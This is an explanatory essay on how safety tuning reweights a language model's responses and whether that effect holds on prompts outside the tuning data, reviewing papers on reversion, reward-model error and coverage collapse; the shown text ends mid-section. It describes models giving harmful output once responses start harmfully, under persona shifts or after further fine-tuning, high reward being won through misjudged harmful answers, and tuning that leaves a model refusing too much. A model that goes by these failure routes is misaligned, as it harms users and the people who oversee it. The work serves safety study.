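# How safety tuning changes a language model's output distribution inside and outside the situations it was tuned on

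## What safety tuning changes, and what it means to be outside its reach

Safety tuning is further training that makes a large language model less likely to give harmful responses, after it has learned to predict text. Developers tune the model on a limited set of prompts, but people then use it on prompts outside that set, such as prompts in other languages, in the middle of long documents, or inside software that lets the model take actions. Several researchers have written formulas for how tuning changes a model's probabilities. Some of these formulas imply that safe behaviour ends where the tuning data ends, though whether it does is mostly an empirical question.

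### A language model as a probability distribution

A language model takes a text x, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible response y. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and whatever part of the response already exists, the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. A sampling program draws one token, appends it, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product over its positions:

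$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position t. If "I" has probability 0.5 as the first token, "cannot" has 0.4 after "I", and "help" has 0.5 after "I cannot", then the model begins its response with those three words one time in ten.

The base model is the network after pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. $P_{\text{pre}}(y \mid x)$ denotes its output distribution, and $P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)$ denotes the distribution after safety tuning. A base model continues text, with no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006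 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with text about governors, gambling law and the calendar. A tuned version of the same model answers in two sentences and stops.

Base and tuned models differ widely in how they respond to harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested the base and tuned versions of two small open models on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the outputs. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful output in 68.6% of cases and the tuned version in none. For Gemma-7B the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. A base model will sometimes continue a harmful request with something harmless, because pretraining text contains plenty of refusals and a lot of irrelevant material. If a tuned Llama-2-7B reverted completely to its base version's behavior, it would therefore give harmful output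 on roughly two thirds of these instructions.

### Support and KL divergence

The support of a distribution is the set of items to which it gives more than zero probability. This is a very weak notion for responses. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) writes out the softmax in full, and its exponential is never zero, so every token gets some probability at every step, as does every response of finite length. Tuning can therefore make a harmful response extremely rare but cannot remove it from the support.

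Being outside the tuning distribution is a more useful notion for prompts, but it needs careful definition. Treat the tuning prompts as draws from a distribution D. The aligned region, meaning the inputs on which tuning is supposed to have its effect, has to be larger than the support of D. If D is just the list of prompts in the dataset, its support excludes almost everything anyone will ever type, including lightly reworded copies of listed prompts, and nobody thinks that tuning fails on every rewording. A theory therefore has to say how much larger the aligned region is. *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) makes the distinction explicit in its notation, which places the support of the tuning data inside a wider set of aligned inputs, which in turn covers only part of the support of the pretraining distribution.

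KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Take a single prompt and sort the possible responses into refusals and compliant answers. Suppose the tuned model refuses with probability 0.9 and the base model with probability 0.3. The divergence of the tuned model from the base model is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7), which is 0.989 − 0.195, or about 0.79 nats. With the two models swapped it comes to about 1.03, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and infinite when P gives probability to something outside the support of Q. (Two bins also hide every difference in wording, so the divergence over full responses is at least as large as the figure from the bins.)

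The KL divergence between two language models depends on the prompt, so they can differ greatly on one prompt and be identical on another. The probability of a response is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. The divergence is therefore a sum with one term per token position, and researchers can use these terms to measure where in a response the tuned model differs from the base model.

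### Three tuning methods and the prompts they use

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on a set of demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs a prompt with a fixed example of a good answer, written by a person or another model. As Lambert explains, the loss normally counts only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than imitate the people asking.

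Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from the SFT model. That model generates several answers to each prompt in a second set, people rank them, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. The language model then answers prompts from a third set while a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the prompts come from a dataset and are often drawn uniformly at random. The model generates the answers itself, so they change as training changes the model.

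Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither the reward model nor the sampling. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) train the model on a collection of triples that stays fixed throughout training. Each triple contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen reference copy of the model.

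OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for RLHF, used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Most came from customers of OpenAI's API, and over 96% of the data was in English. During training, labellers were told to put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness when the two conflicted, so this was only partly safety tuning in the modern sense. Recent recipes use more data. Tülu 3, an openly documented one from 2024, used around a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs.

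RLHF and DPO aim at the same objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here π is the model in training, r the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. For each prompt, the best solution is the reference distribution with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) is one of the papers that derive this result.

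The outer average runs only over prompts from D, so the objective contains no reward or penalty term for a prompt that D never produces. Every behaviour on that prompt is equally good under the objective. What the model does there depends on how the network shares its parameters between inputs, which the objective does not specify. Rafailov and colleagues listed the behaviour of DPO models on unfamiliar inputs among their open questions. Any claim that the model reverts outside the tuning data, or that it does not, therefore needs an extra assumption about generalisation.

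In both InstructGPT and DPO, the reference model is usually the SFT model, not the base model, though several of the formal accounts write $P_{\text{pre}}$ in its place for simplicity. A model that drifted back to its reference would therefore return to a model that had already learned to answer questions and perhaps to refuse some of them. The training objective for the main InstructGPT models also included a term that applied outside D. OpenAI deliberately kept these models close to their pretrained behaviour on ordinary text by mixing next-token training on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, in order to repair losses on standard language benchmarks.

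Testing often stays inside D as well. The InstructGPT team mainly measured human preference on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. The prompts were new but came from the same source, so a good score on them is evidence about the centre of the aligned region but gives little information about its edge.

### The chat template

A language model receives a conversation as one string of tokens, organised by fixed markup called the chat template. The template wraps each message in special markers and labels it with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Each model family has its own markup, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records entirely different token sequences serving the same purpose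 across a range of open models.

All the later stages of training use this template, while text from the web rarely contains it. Lambert says that after SFT, a specific sequence of tokens can cue the model to answer as an assistant. The template is therefore an attractive boundary for the aligned region, since it is visible and a program can check for it. Lian and colleagues use it as their leading example of such a boundary, and claim that the model reverts to pretrained behaviour beyond it.

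Measurements suggest that the boundary of safety tuning's reach is blurry. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) scored models for safety under several prompt formats after distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. The format could substantially change the size of the safety loss, but no single component of the template accounted for all of it, and some of the effects varied from model to model. One would expect a cleaner pattern if the template switched the model between two modes of behaviour.

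### Four meanings of "outside"

Work on the limits of safety tuning covers at least four different situations, and evidence about one may be weak evidence about the others.

The clearest case is a prompt unlike those used in tuning. Examples include a request in a language that made up very little of the tuning data, and a long task with software tools given to a model tuned only on short conversations. Prompts differ from the tuning data by degrees, and it is rarely obvious which differences matter. A prompt in Swahili may share few tokens with the English data but have a similar internal representation in the network.

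A context can also contain strong evidence for a different kind of speaker. A base model has learned to continue text by many kinds of author, and it uses the text so far to narrow down which kind is writing. Tuning makes the helpful assistant the usual speaker. In a harmless example from Lambert, a system message describes a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the responses change accordingly. A prompt can point to a different character even when its subject and markup resemble those in the tuning data.

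Later positions in a response can also be outside the reach of safety tuning. When the model chooses its fiftieth token, its input is the prompt plus the forty-nine tokens before it, and that combination may be unfamiliar even if the prompt came from the tuning set. Qi and colleagues point out that this is likely when the response starts out harmful, because people seldom write demonstrations that begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal. A model that has learned to refuse from the first word also hardly ever generates a harmful beginning during reinforcement learning. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical argument for the same outcome, in which training mainly changes the early tokens and leaves the later ones close to the base model.

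Finally, someone may train the model again. The prompt can then be identical to one on which the tuned model behaved well, since the weights are what changed. Qi and colleagues cite earlier findings that further fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the new data is benign. Here "outside" means later in the model's history, and a return to base behaviour would result from how training changes the weights. In the other three cases the weights stay fixed and the inputs are unfamiliar, so a theory that is right about further training could easily be wrong about those cases.

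### Reversion, transfer, or something else

On inputs that are outside in any of these ways, the tuned model may revert to the base model, meaning that $P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)$ is close to $P_{\text{pre}}(y \mid x)$ there. The tuning may instead transfer, meaning that the change made on the tuning prompts also appears on the new ones. Or the model may behave in a way that neither the base model nor the tuned model on familiar prompts would, such as refusing harmless requests in an unfamiliar format or showing a kind of misconduct that a later stage of training introduced.

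There are decent reasons to expect either of the first two outcomes, reversion or transfer. Reversion is plausible because tuning usually takes much less compute than pretraining. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, at 147,000 GPU hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining the model underneath. He also observes that reinforcement learning tends to leave general abilities intact. Tülu 3, for example, was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts and kept its performance on a broad range of other tasks. Transfer is plausible because instruction tuning helps on instructions outside the tuning set, which Rafailov and colleagues treat as established, and Lambert reports that RLHF generalises across domains far better than instruction tuning alone. These observations are compatible, since a method may spread a new habit widely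 without damaging old skills. Lambert also thinks the view that tuning only draws out what a base model already contains fits light recipes better than the heavy ones behind current frontier models, so results from 7-billion-parameter models of 2023 may not apply to the systems of 2026.

A count of harmful responses is not enough to tell the outcomes apart. Suppose a tuned model gives harmful output on none of its familiar prompts and on 20% of an unfamiliar set. If the base model gives harmful output on 70% of the unfamiliar set, most of the tuning has evidently transferred. If the base model's rate is also 20%, reversion is plausible but unproven, because two models can be harmful equally often in different ways. The direct test is to compare the two models' output distributions on the same inputs, for example by KL divergence. That requires the probabilities of both models, and for most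 commercial systems the developer has never released the base model.

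## Tuning as a reweighting of the base model's responses

RLHF and DPO share an objective that trades off reward against KL divergence from the base model, and this objective gives the simplest account of how $P_{\text{tuned}}$ relates to $P_{\text{pre}}$. If training finds the best possible trade-off, $P_{\text{tuned}}$ is $P_{\text{pre}}$ with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

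Korbak and colleagues reached this account by asking what the KL penalty is for. A model trained on reward alone should put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Experiments in translation, summarisation and dialogue had already found milder forms of this collapse, with less fluent and more repetitive text. The penalty prevents the collapse, and Korbak and colleagues showed that it also turns reward maximisation into a Bayesian update of the base model.

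### The best distribution for one prompt

Fix a prompt x and leave it out of the notation for now. The aim is to find the distribution π that maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence from the base model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{P_{\text{pre}}(y)}$$

($P_{\text{pre}}$ stands here for whichever reference model the developer chose.) Both sums run over the same responses with the same weights π(y). Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), they combine into one:

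$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{P_{\text{pre}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is nearly a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and let π*(y) be the denominator divided by Z. Then

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the unique optimum. With the prompt restored, a perfectly trained model is

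$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{pre}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

which is exponential reweighting. The last version of J also gives the price of missing the optimum, which is β times the divergence from π*.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous and the base model has only three possible responses. It refuses with probability 0.10, gives safe help with probability 0.30, and gives a harmful answer with probability 0.60. The reward is 1 for refusing or giving safe help and 0 for the harmful answer.

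At β = 0.25, the factor exp(r/β) is e⁴, about 54.6, for the two acceptable responses and 1 for the harmful one. Multiplying the base probabilities by these factors gives 5.46, 16.38 and 0.60, which sum to Z = 22.44. Dividing each product by Z gives the tuned probabilities. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so tuning changes the probabilities more.

| Response | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
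|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 10% | 16.1% | 24.3% | 25.0% |
| Safe help | 1 | 30% | 48.3% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 60% | 35.6% | 2.7% | 0.007% |

The probability of the harmful answer never reaches zero, because the exponential of a finite reward is always positive. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves the same for a wider family of objectives with a KL penalty. If a policy gives zero probability to a response the base model can produce, moving a small probability ε onto that response changes the reward in proportion to ε but improves the KL term in proportion to ε ln(1/ε). The improvement is larger than any loss of reward once ε is small enough, so the original policy was not optimal.

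Refusal and safe help keep their 1:3 ratio at every β because they earn the same reward. If the reward depends only on whether a response is acceptable or harmful, everything else about the acceptable responses, such as their style and the share that are refusals, comes from the base model. Likewise, the few harmful answers that remain after tuning should look like a sample of the base model's harmful answers. Anyone with access to both models could check this prediction.

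The result also depends heavily on how often the base model answers harmfully. Tuning multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by exp(−1/β), which is about 0.018 at β = 0.25. Odds of 60 to 40 become roughly 1 to 36. But if the base model answers a prompt harmfully 99 times in 100, the tuned model still does so 64% of the time under the same reward and penalty. A perfectly tuned model can therefore behave badly on a prompt well inside the tuning distribution, without any failure of generalisation.

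### A Bayesian update, and the special case of a filter

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. Exponential reweighting has the same form, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. To make the correspondence exact, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes/no event whose probability given a response is exp(r), with β absorbed into r. A probability cannot exceed one, so the reward r must be zero or negative. This is not a real restriction, because subtracting a constant from every reward changes only the normalizing constant Z.

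In the example, subtracting 1 makes the rewards 0, 0 and −1. At β = 0.25 the likelihoods are 1, 1 and 0.018. A noisy checker with these likelihoods would pass every acceptable response and 1.8% of the harmful ones. If we draw responses from the base model until one passes, that response follows exactly the tuned distribution. About 41% of draws pass, so this takes about 2.4 draws on average. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat filtering at the time of use and training by reinforcement learning as two ways to approximate the same target distribution.

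If the checker makes no mistakes, the update becomes strict conditioning. Let b(y) be 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other. Then

$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{pre}}(y \mid x)\, b(y)}{Z(x)}$$

and Z(x) is the base model's probability of responding acceptably, here 0.40. The result is 25% refusal, 75% safe help and no harmful answers at all. (The paper's own example, a chatbot that must never curse, sets b to 1 for text that does contain a curse. This must be a slip, as the next sentence gives such text probability zero. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis, repeats it.)

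Strict conditioning is the limit of exponential reweighting as β goes to zero, provided the reward takes only two values. With a graded reward, the limit is stricter, because probability concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model supports (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). If safe help had a reward of 1 and refusal 0.9, the ratio between them would go from 3:1 in the base model to about 8:1 at β = 0.1 and roughly 66,000:1 at β = 0.01. A small β can therefore nearly eliminate a kind of response that the people giving feedback rated only slightly lower.

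The Bayesian view distinguishes two ways tuning can go wrong, neither of them specific to unfamiliar prompts. A developer may define the wrong target because the reward is too high or too low for some responses, or may define the right target but train a network that does not match it.

### Reading the reward off the two models

Rafailov and colleagues built DPO by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

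$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{pre}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

In the example at β = 0.25, the scaled log ratio is 0.222 for refusal, 0.222 for safe help and −0.778 for the harmful answer. Adding β ln Z, which is 0.778, recovers the rewards 1, 1 and 0. Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real model. DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The term β ln Z is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels, and DPO needs no separate reward model.

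Preference data cannot distinguish two reward functions that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt, because both predict the same preferences. Both also lead to the same optimal model, so the log ratio can show how tuning ranks responses to a given prompt but not whether one prompt is more dangerous than another.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) point out in *PoEM* that any tuned model is exactly optimal for *some* reward, namely β times its own log ratio to the base model. Comparing the two models therefore can't refute exponential reweighting if the reward is inferred from those same models. The account is testable only when r is the reward that training actually used.

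Hamidieh and colleagues ran something close to such a test. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, the formula implies that its optimal model is a weighted combination, in log probabilities, of the models trained on the old rewards. They trained language models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters on a range of rewards, combined them this way, and compared the result with a model trained directly on the summed reward. The combination recovered most of the reward gain, often with errors no larger than the difference between two runs of the same training. This is decent evidence that the formula roughly describes real training, but only inside the aligned region, because the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

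The log ratio also lets us define reversion and transfer precisely. Reversion means that the log ratio is zero for every response to an unfamiliar prompt. If tuning transfers instead, the log ratios of acceptable and harmful responses differ by about as much as they do on tuning prompts.

### Prompts that the objective never sees

The objective averages J over prompts drawn from D. Averaging the identity derived earlier gives the exact cost of falling short of the optimum:

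$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

A prompt with zero weight in D adds nothing to this average, so the reweighting formula doesn't predict whether the model will revert to the base model's responses on that prompt or whether the effects of tuning will transfer to it. The formula is nevertheless often written as if it held for every x.

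The objective also does little to constrain the model on prompts that are rare in D. In the worked example, a model that reverts completely loses 0.378 units of J on that prompt at β = 0.25. If such prompts make up one in ten thousand of D, the loss on the whole objective is less than 0.00004, which ordinary training noise would hide.

A prediction requires a further assumption, and a toy model shows how much the prediction depends on it. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) study models in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response. The tuned model is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of that sum, and training adjusts the weights in the sum. Suppose these weights all start at zero, so that training starts from the reference model, and every tuning prompt is a chat message.

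If a single feature marks harmful content wherever it appears, training on chats lowers its weight to −4 (at β = 0.25). Harmful answers then become rarer by the same factor in long documents as in chats, which is complete transfer. If one feature marks harmful content in chats and another marks it in documents, training changes only the chat feature's weight. The document feature's weight stays at zero, so the model responds to documents exactly as the base model does. These two models behave identically on every tuning prompt. A model whose only relevant feature marks refusals would refuse more often everywhere, including on harmless requests.

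*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about shared parameters, which let learning from observed samples carry over to unseen prompts. A model with a separate parameter for every combination of prompt and response would revert to the base model's responses on every prompt it had not seen. Real networks share nearly all their parameters, so some transfer is almost certain, but which prompts share the relevant features depends on pretraining. The two-branch formula and the view of tuning as conditioning on a character both rely on an assumption about which prompts these are.

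### What theorems guarantee on new prompts

Li and colleagues prove that, for their linear model, the gap between the trained model's score on the whole prompt distribution and the best possible score shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tuning prompts. The proof requires what they call feature coverage, which means that as the dataset grows, the part of any new prompt's features that lies outside the span of the tuning prompts' features shrinks toward zero. In the toy model with separate features for chats and documents, adding more chats never covers the document feature, so the guarantee does not apply. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is available in training and that new prompts come from the same distribution as the tuning prompts.

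Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, drop the linear reward and allow the prompts to change. They bound the difference between the score that a developer measures, using a learned reward on a finite sample, and the score under the true reward in deployment. For one fixed model, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

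$$\text{difference} \le (1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right) + C\sqrt{L} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,\,0)\big]$$

The part with square roots of 1/n and 1/nK is sampling error from using n prompts and K responses to each. L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution it was trained on, and C is a coverage coefficient that amplifies this error when the deployed model's prompts and responses differ from the reward model's training data. The last term is the bias from clipping the log ratio ℓ between the tuned and reference models at ±τ, which developers commonly do to keep training stable.

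The coverage coefficient is at most the product of a prompt part and a policy part. The prompt part is the root mean square of the ratio of each prompt's frequency in deployment to its frequency in the preference data. The policy part is the same measure for responses, comparing the tuned model with the reference model on the prompt where this value is largest. Both parts must be finite, rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the reward model's training error must be bounded, and the log ratio must have a finite average size in deployment. The sampling term also requires a bounded range, which clipping provides.

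Tang and colleagues then use a technique called PAC-Bayes to extend the bound to models that a developer picks after seeing the data. The technique adds a complexity term to the sampling error. This term measures how far the choice of parameters departs from a distribution fixed in advance, and it can be modest. For example, picking the best of a hundred fixed checkpoints raises the sampling error by about half.

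With plausible numbers, the bound is informative about sampling error but much less so about reward-model error when deployment prompts differ from the preference data. With 10,000 prompts, one response each, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, the sampling error is below 0.09 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. If some kind of prompt makes up 10% of deployment but only 0.1% of the preference data, the prompt part of the coverage coefficient is about 3.3. The policy part is about 1.5 for the three-response example at β = 0.25. Multiplying a typical reward-model error of 0.1 by both parts gives a bound of about 0.5, which is half the reward scale.

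The bound is looser for realistic responses. The coverage coefficient is always at least the exponential of half the KL divergence between deployment and the reward model's training data. If the prompts match but the tuned model is five nats from its reference, the coefficient is at least 12, and a reward error of 0.1 gives a bound above 1, which holds trivially. If some kind of deployed prompt never appears in the preference data, the coefficient is infinite, so the bound gives no information in the case that matters for reversion. A developer also couldn't compute the bound in full, because L depends on a true reward that nobody observes directly.

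The theory is more useful as advice on collecting data. If every response takes the same effort to generate, the bound supports collecting one response to each of many prompts rather than many responses to a few. It also supports collecting preference data on prompts and responses similar to those the deployed model will receive and produce.

### Small errors in the reward, large errors in the model

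The coverage coefficient describes a risk that exists even without new prompts. A reward model can be accurate on average but badly wrong about rare responses, which training then makes common. Lukas calls this an error-regret mismatch in a post on the forum LessWrong about a 2025 paper written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and three others. Regret is how far a model's true reward falls short of the best achievable, on a scale from 0 to 1. A data distribution counts as safe if every reward model with low average error on it leads to a model with low regret.

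The theory guarantees that any data distribution that gives positive probability to every prompt and response is safe if the average error is below a threshold proportional to the probability of the rarest prompt-response pair. If that pair has probability one in a trillion and the developer wants regret below 0.1, the guarantee requires an average error under one in ten trillion. This requirement comes from the case without a KL penalty, where it is tight up to a factor of about 1.4.

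Another theorem covers RLHF with the penalty. If every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give, then some reward model fits the preference data well but still leads to a policy with high regret. This holds for any choice of prompts, so covering a wider range of prompts does not remove the problem. Lukas gives the example of a harmful answer in an unusual style. People rarely see that style when they compare answers, so a wrong score for it hardly affects the reward model's training error.

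Suppose the worked example also includes a harmful answer in a rare style, with base probability one in a million. By the reweighting formula, at β = 0.1 a mistaken reward of 2.3 is enough to give this answer half of the tuned model's probability, yet the mistake adds only about 0.000002 to the reward model's average error. At β = 0.25, the answer needs a mistaken reward of 4.2 to reach the same share. If rewards were capped at 1, which the refusal and the safe help already earn, the harmful answer's probability would be only about two or three in a million. A cap on the reward, which Tang and colleagues assume and Lukas does not, therefore removes the simplest version of the problem. It does not help once β is so small that slight reward differences below the cap determine which responses the tuned model gives.

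These are worst-case results, because a data distribution counts as unsafe if it allows even one bad reward model, however unlikely training is to produce it. Lukas notes that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and offers the theorems only as weak evidence that current methods are too immature for high-stakes use. It is still an open question whether the mismatch explains failures in deployed models. The theorems do show that a reward model performing well on the tuning distribution does not guarantee that the tuned model will behave well there.

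*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, Apple, 2026) derives the exact loss from a faulty reward. The loss depends on the exponential of the ratio of the reward error to the KL penalty, so a weaker penalty makes the same error exponentially more damaging. Averaging several reward models helps only partly, because independent errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, but shared errors remain. Reward models fine-tuned from the same base model are likely to share some errors.

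### How much reward a given distance buys

The main result of Monteiro Paes and colleagues is the largest reward gain possible for a given KL divergence. It follows from the formula in a few lines. At the optimum, the log ratio of tuned to base model is r/β − ln Z. Its average under the tuned model is the divergence of tuned from base, and its average under the base model is minus the divergence of base from tuned. Subtracting one average from the other removes ln Z and leaves

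$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tuned}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{pre}}[r] = \beta\Big( D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{tuned}} \| P_{\text{pre}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{pre}} \| P_{\text{tuned}}) \Big)$$

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the worked example at β = 0.25, the two divergences are 0.782 and 1.511 nats. A quarter of their sum is 0.573, which matches the rise in expected reward from 0.400 to 0.973.

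Tuning can make a model safe with only a small KL divergence from the base model. Removing the harmful answer altogether takes only 0.916 nats, because the base model already behaves acceptably 40% of the time. In general, the divergence under strict conditioning is the negative logarithm of the base model's probability of an acceptable response, so it is large only where the base model almost never behaves well. The identity also helps explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in earlier RLHF experiments, which Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account had left unexplained. When rewards follow a normal distribution, the two divergences are equal and the square-root relationship is exact.

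The same gain equals a covariance under the base model alone, so researchers can estimate it before any training by sampling from the base model and scoring the samples. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough. Since the result holds for each prompt separately, the estimate would also work on prompts outside the tuning data. Researchers could then compare it with the tuned model's actual reward on those prompts, which should match the base model's reward if the tuned model reverts to base behavior, or the best achievable reward at the same β if the reweighting transfers fully. The paper does not make this comparison.

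It does compare training methods with the limit, on summarisation and on safety. The safety comparison started from Zephyr-7B, an instruction-tuned model, and used prompts written to draw out harmful answers. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit at every distance from the starting model. DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well below it throughout, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-N is not a practical substitute because reaching the largest distances took nearly 10,000 responses per prompt. But the result shows that trained models can fall far short of the formula's optimum even on the kind of prompt they trained on.

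### Why training can stop short of the optimum

Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest too few samples per prompt and poorly calibrated rewards as possible causes. Theoretical work on coverage suggests another. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage by how often good responses are more than N times as likely under a target distribution as under the pretrained model. Such responses are hard to find in N attempts, and the paper proves that best-of-N sampling succeeds when these hard-to-find responses are rare and fails when they are common. Reinforcement learning seems to need similar coverage, because it can only reinforce responses that the model produces. If a base model gives a careful, safe answer to some prompt once in a million attempts, training will probably never sample one.

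Good coverage at the start does not guarantee fast training. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average number of attempts a model needs to produce an optimal response, which would be 2.5 for the base model in the worked example. They construct a case with a single prompt in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average. They train it with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO and GRPO descend, using exact gradients to remove sampling noise. The expected reward rises steadily, but in the first phase of training the probability of the optimal response falls until it is exponentially small, the gradient nearly vanishes, and training stalls. Getting within ε of the best reward takes a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

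With a softmax, each training step changes a response's score in proportion to its current probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.50 and earns a reward of 0.9, gives safe help with probability 0.17 and earns 1, and otherwise answers harmfully and earns 0. The score for refusing then rises about twice as fast as the score for safe help, because refusals are more common. Exponential reweighting would shift the balance towards safe help, but the first steps of training shift it towards refusal. Stopping early could therefore leave a model that refuses too much even though safe help earns a higher reward.

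A KL penalty tied to the base model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the model to improve much, and a weak penalty pulls the model back only after coverage has become exponentially bad. The theorem covers a constructed case, and it is unknown how often the collapse happens in real safety tuning. Huang and colleagues expect it to persist in practice because the construction is so simple.

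Their remedy is to use a strong penalty and regularly reset the reference to the latest version of the model, so each round requires only a small change. For models that reweight fixed features, they prove that the number of training steps grows only polynomially. If every round reached its optimum, t rounds would multiply each base probability by exp(tr/β), so four rounds at β = 1 would produce the same distribution as one round at β = 0.25. When a developer resets the reference, the model can therefore move further from its base than the published β implies.

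## A two-branch formula that predicts a return to pretrained behaviour

Exponential reweighting does not determine how the tuned model behaves on prompts that the objective never samples. Lian and colleagues use a theorem to argue that safety tuning reweights the base model's responses only inside the aligned region, and that on all other inputs the model reverts to what it learned in pretraining. Few papers state the case for reversion so explicitly, so the argument deserves a line-by-line check. Most of the proofs fail, but a weaker, conditional version of the claim is correct.

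### The theory

Lian and colleagues describe every tuning method as the minimisation of one loss:

$$\theta_{\text{align}} = \arg\min_\theta \big[\, L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \gamma R(\theta) \,\big]$$

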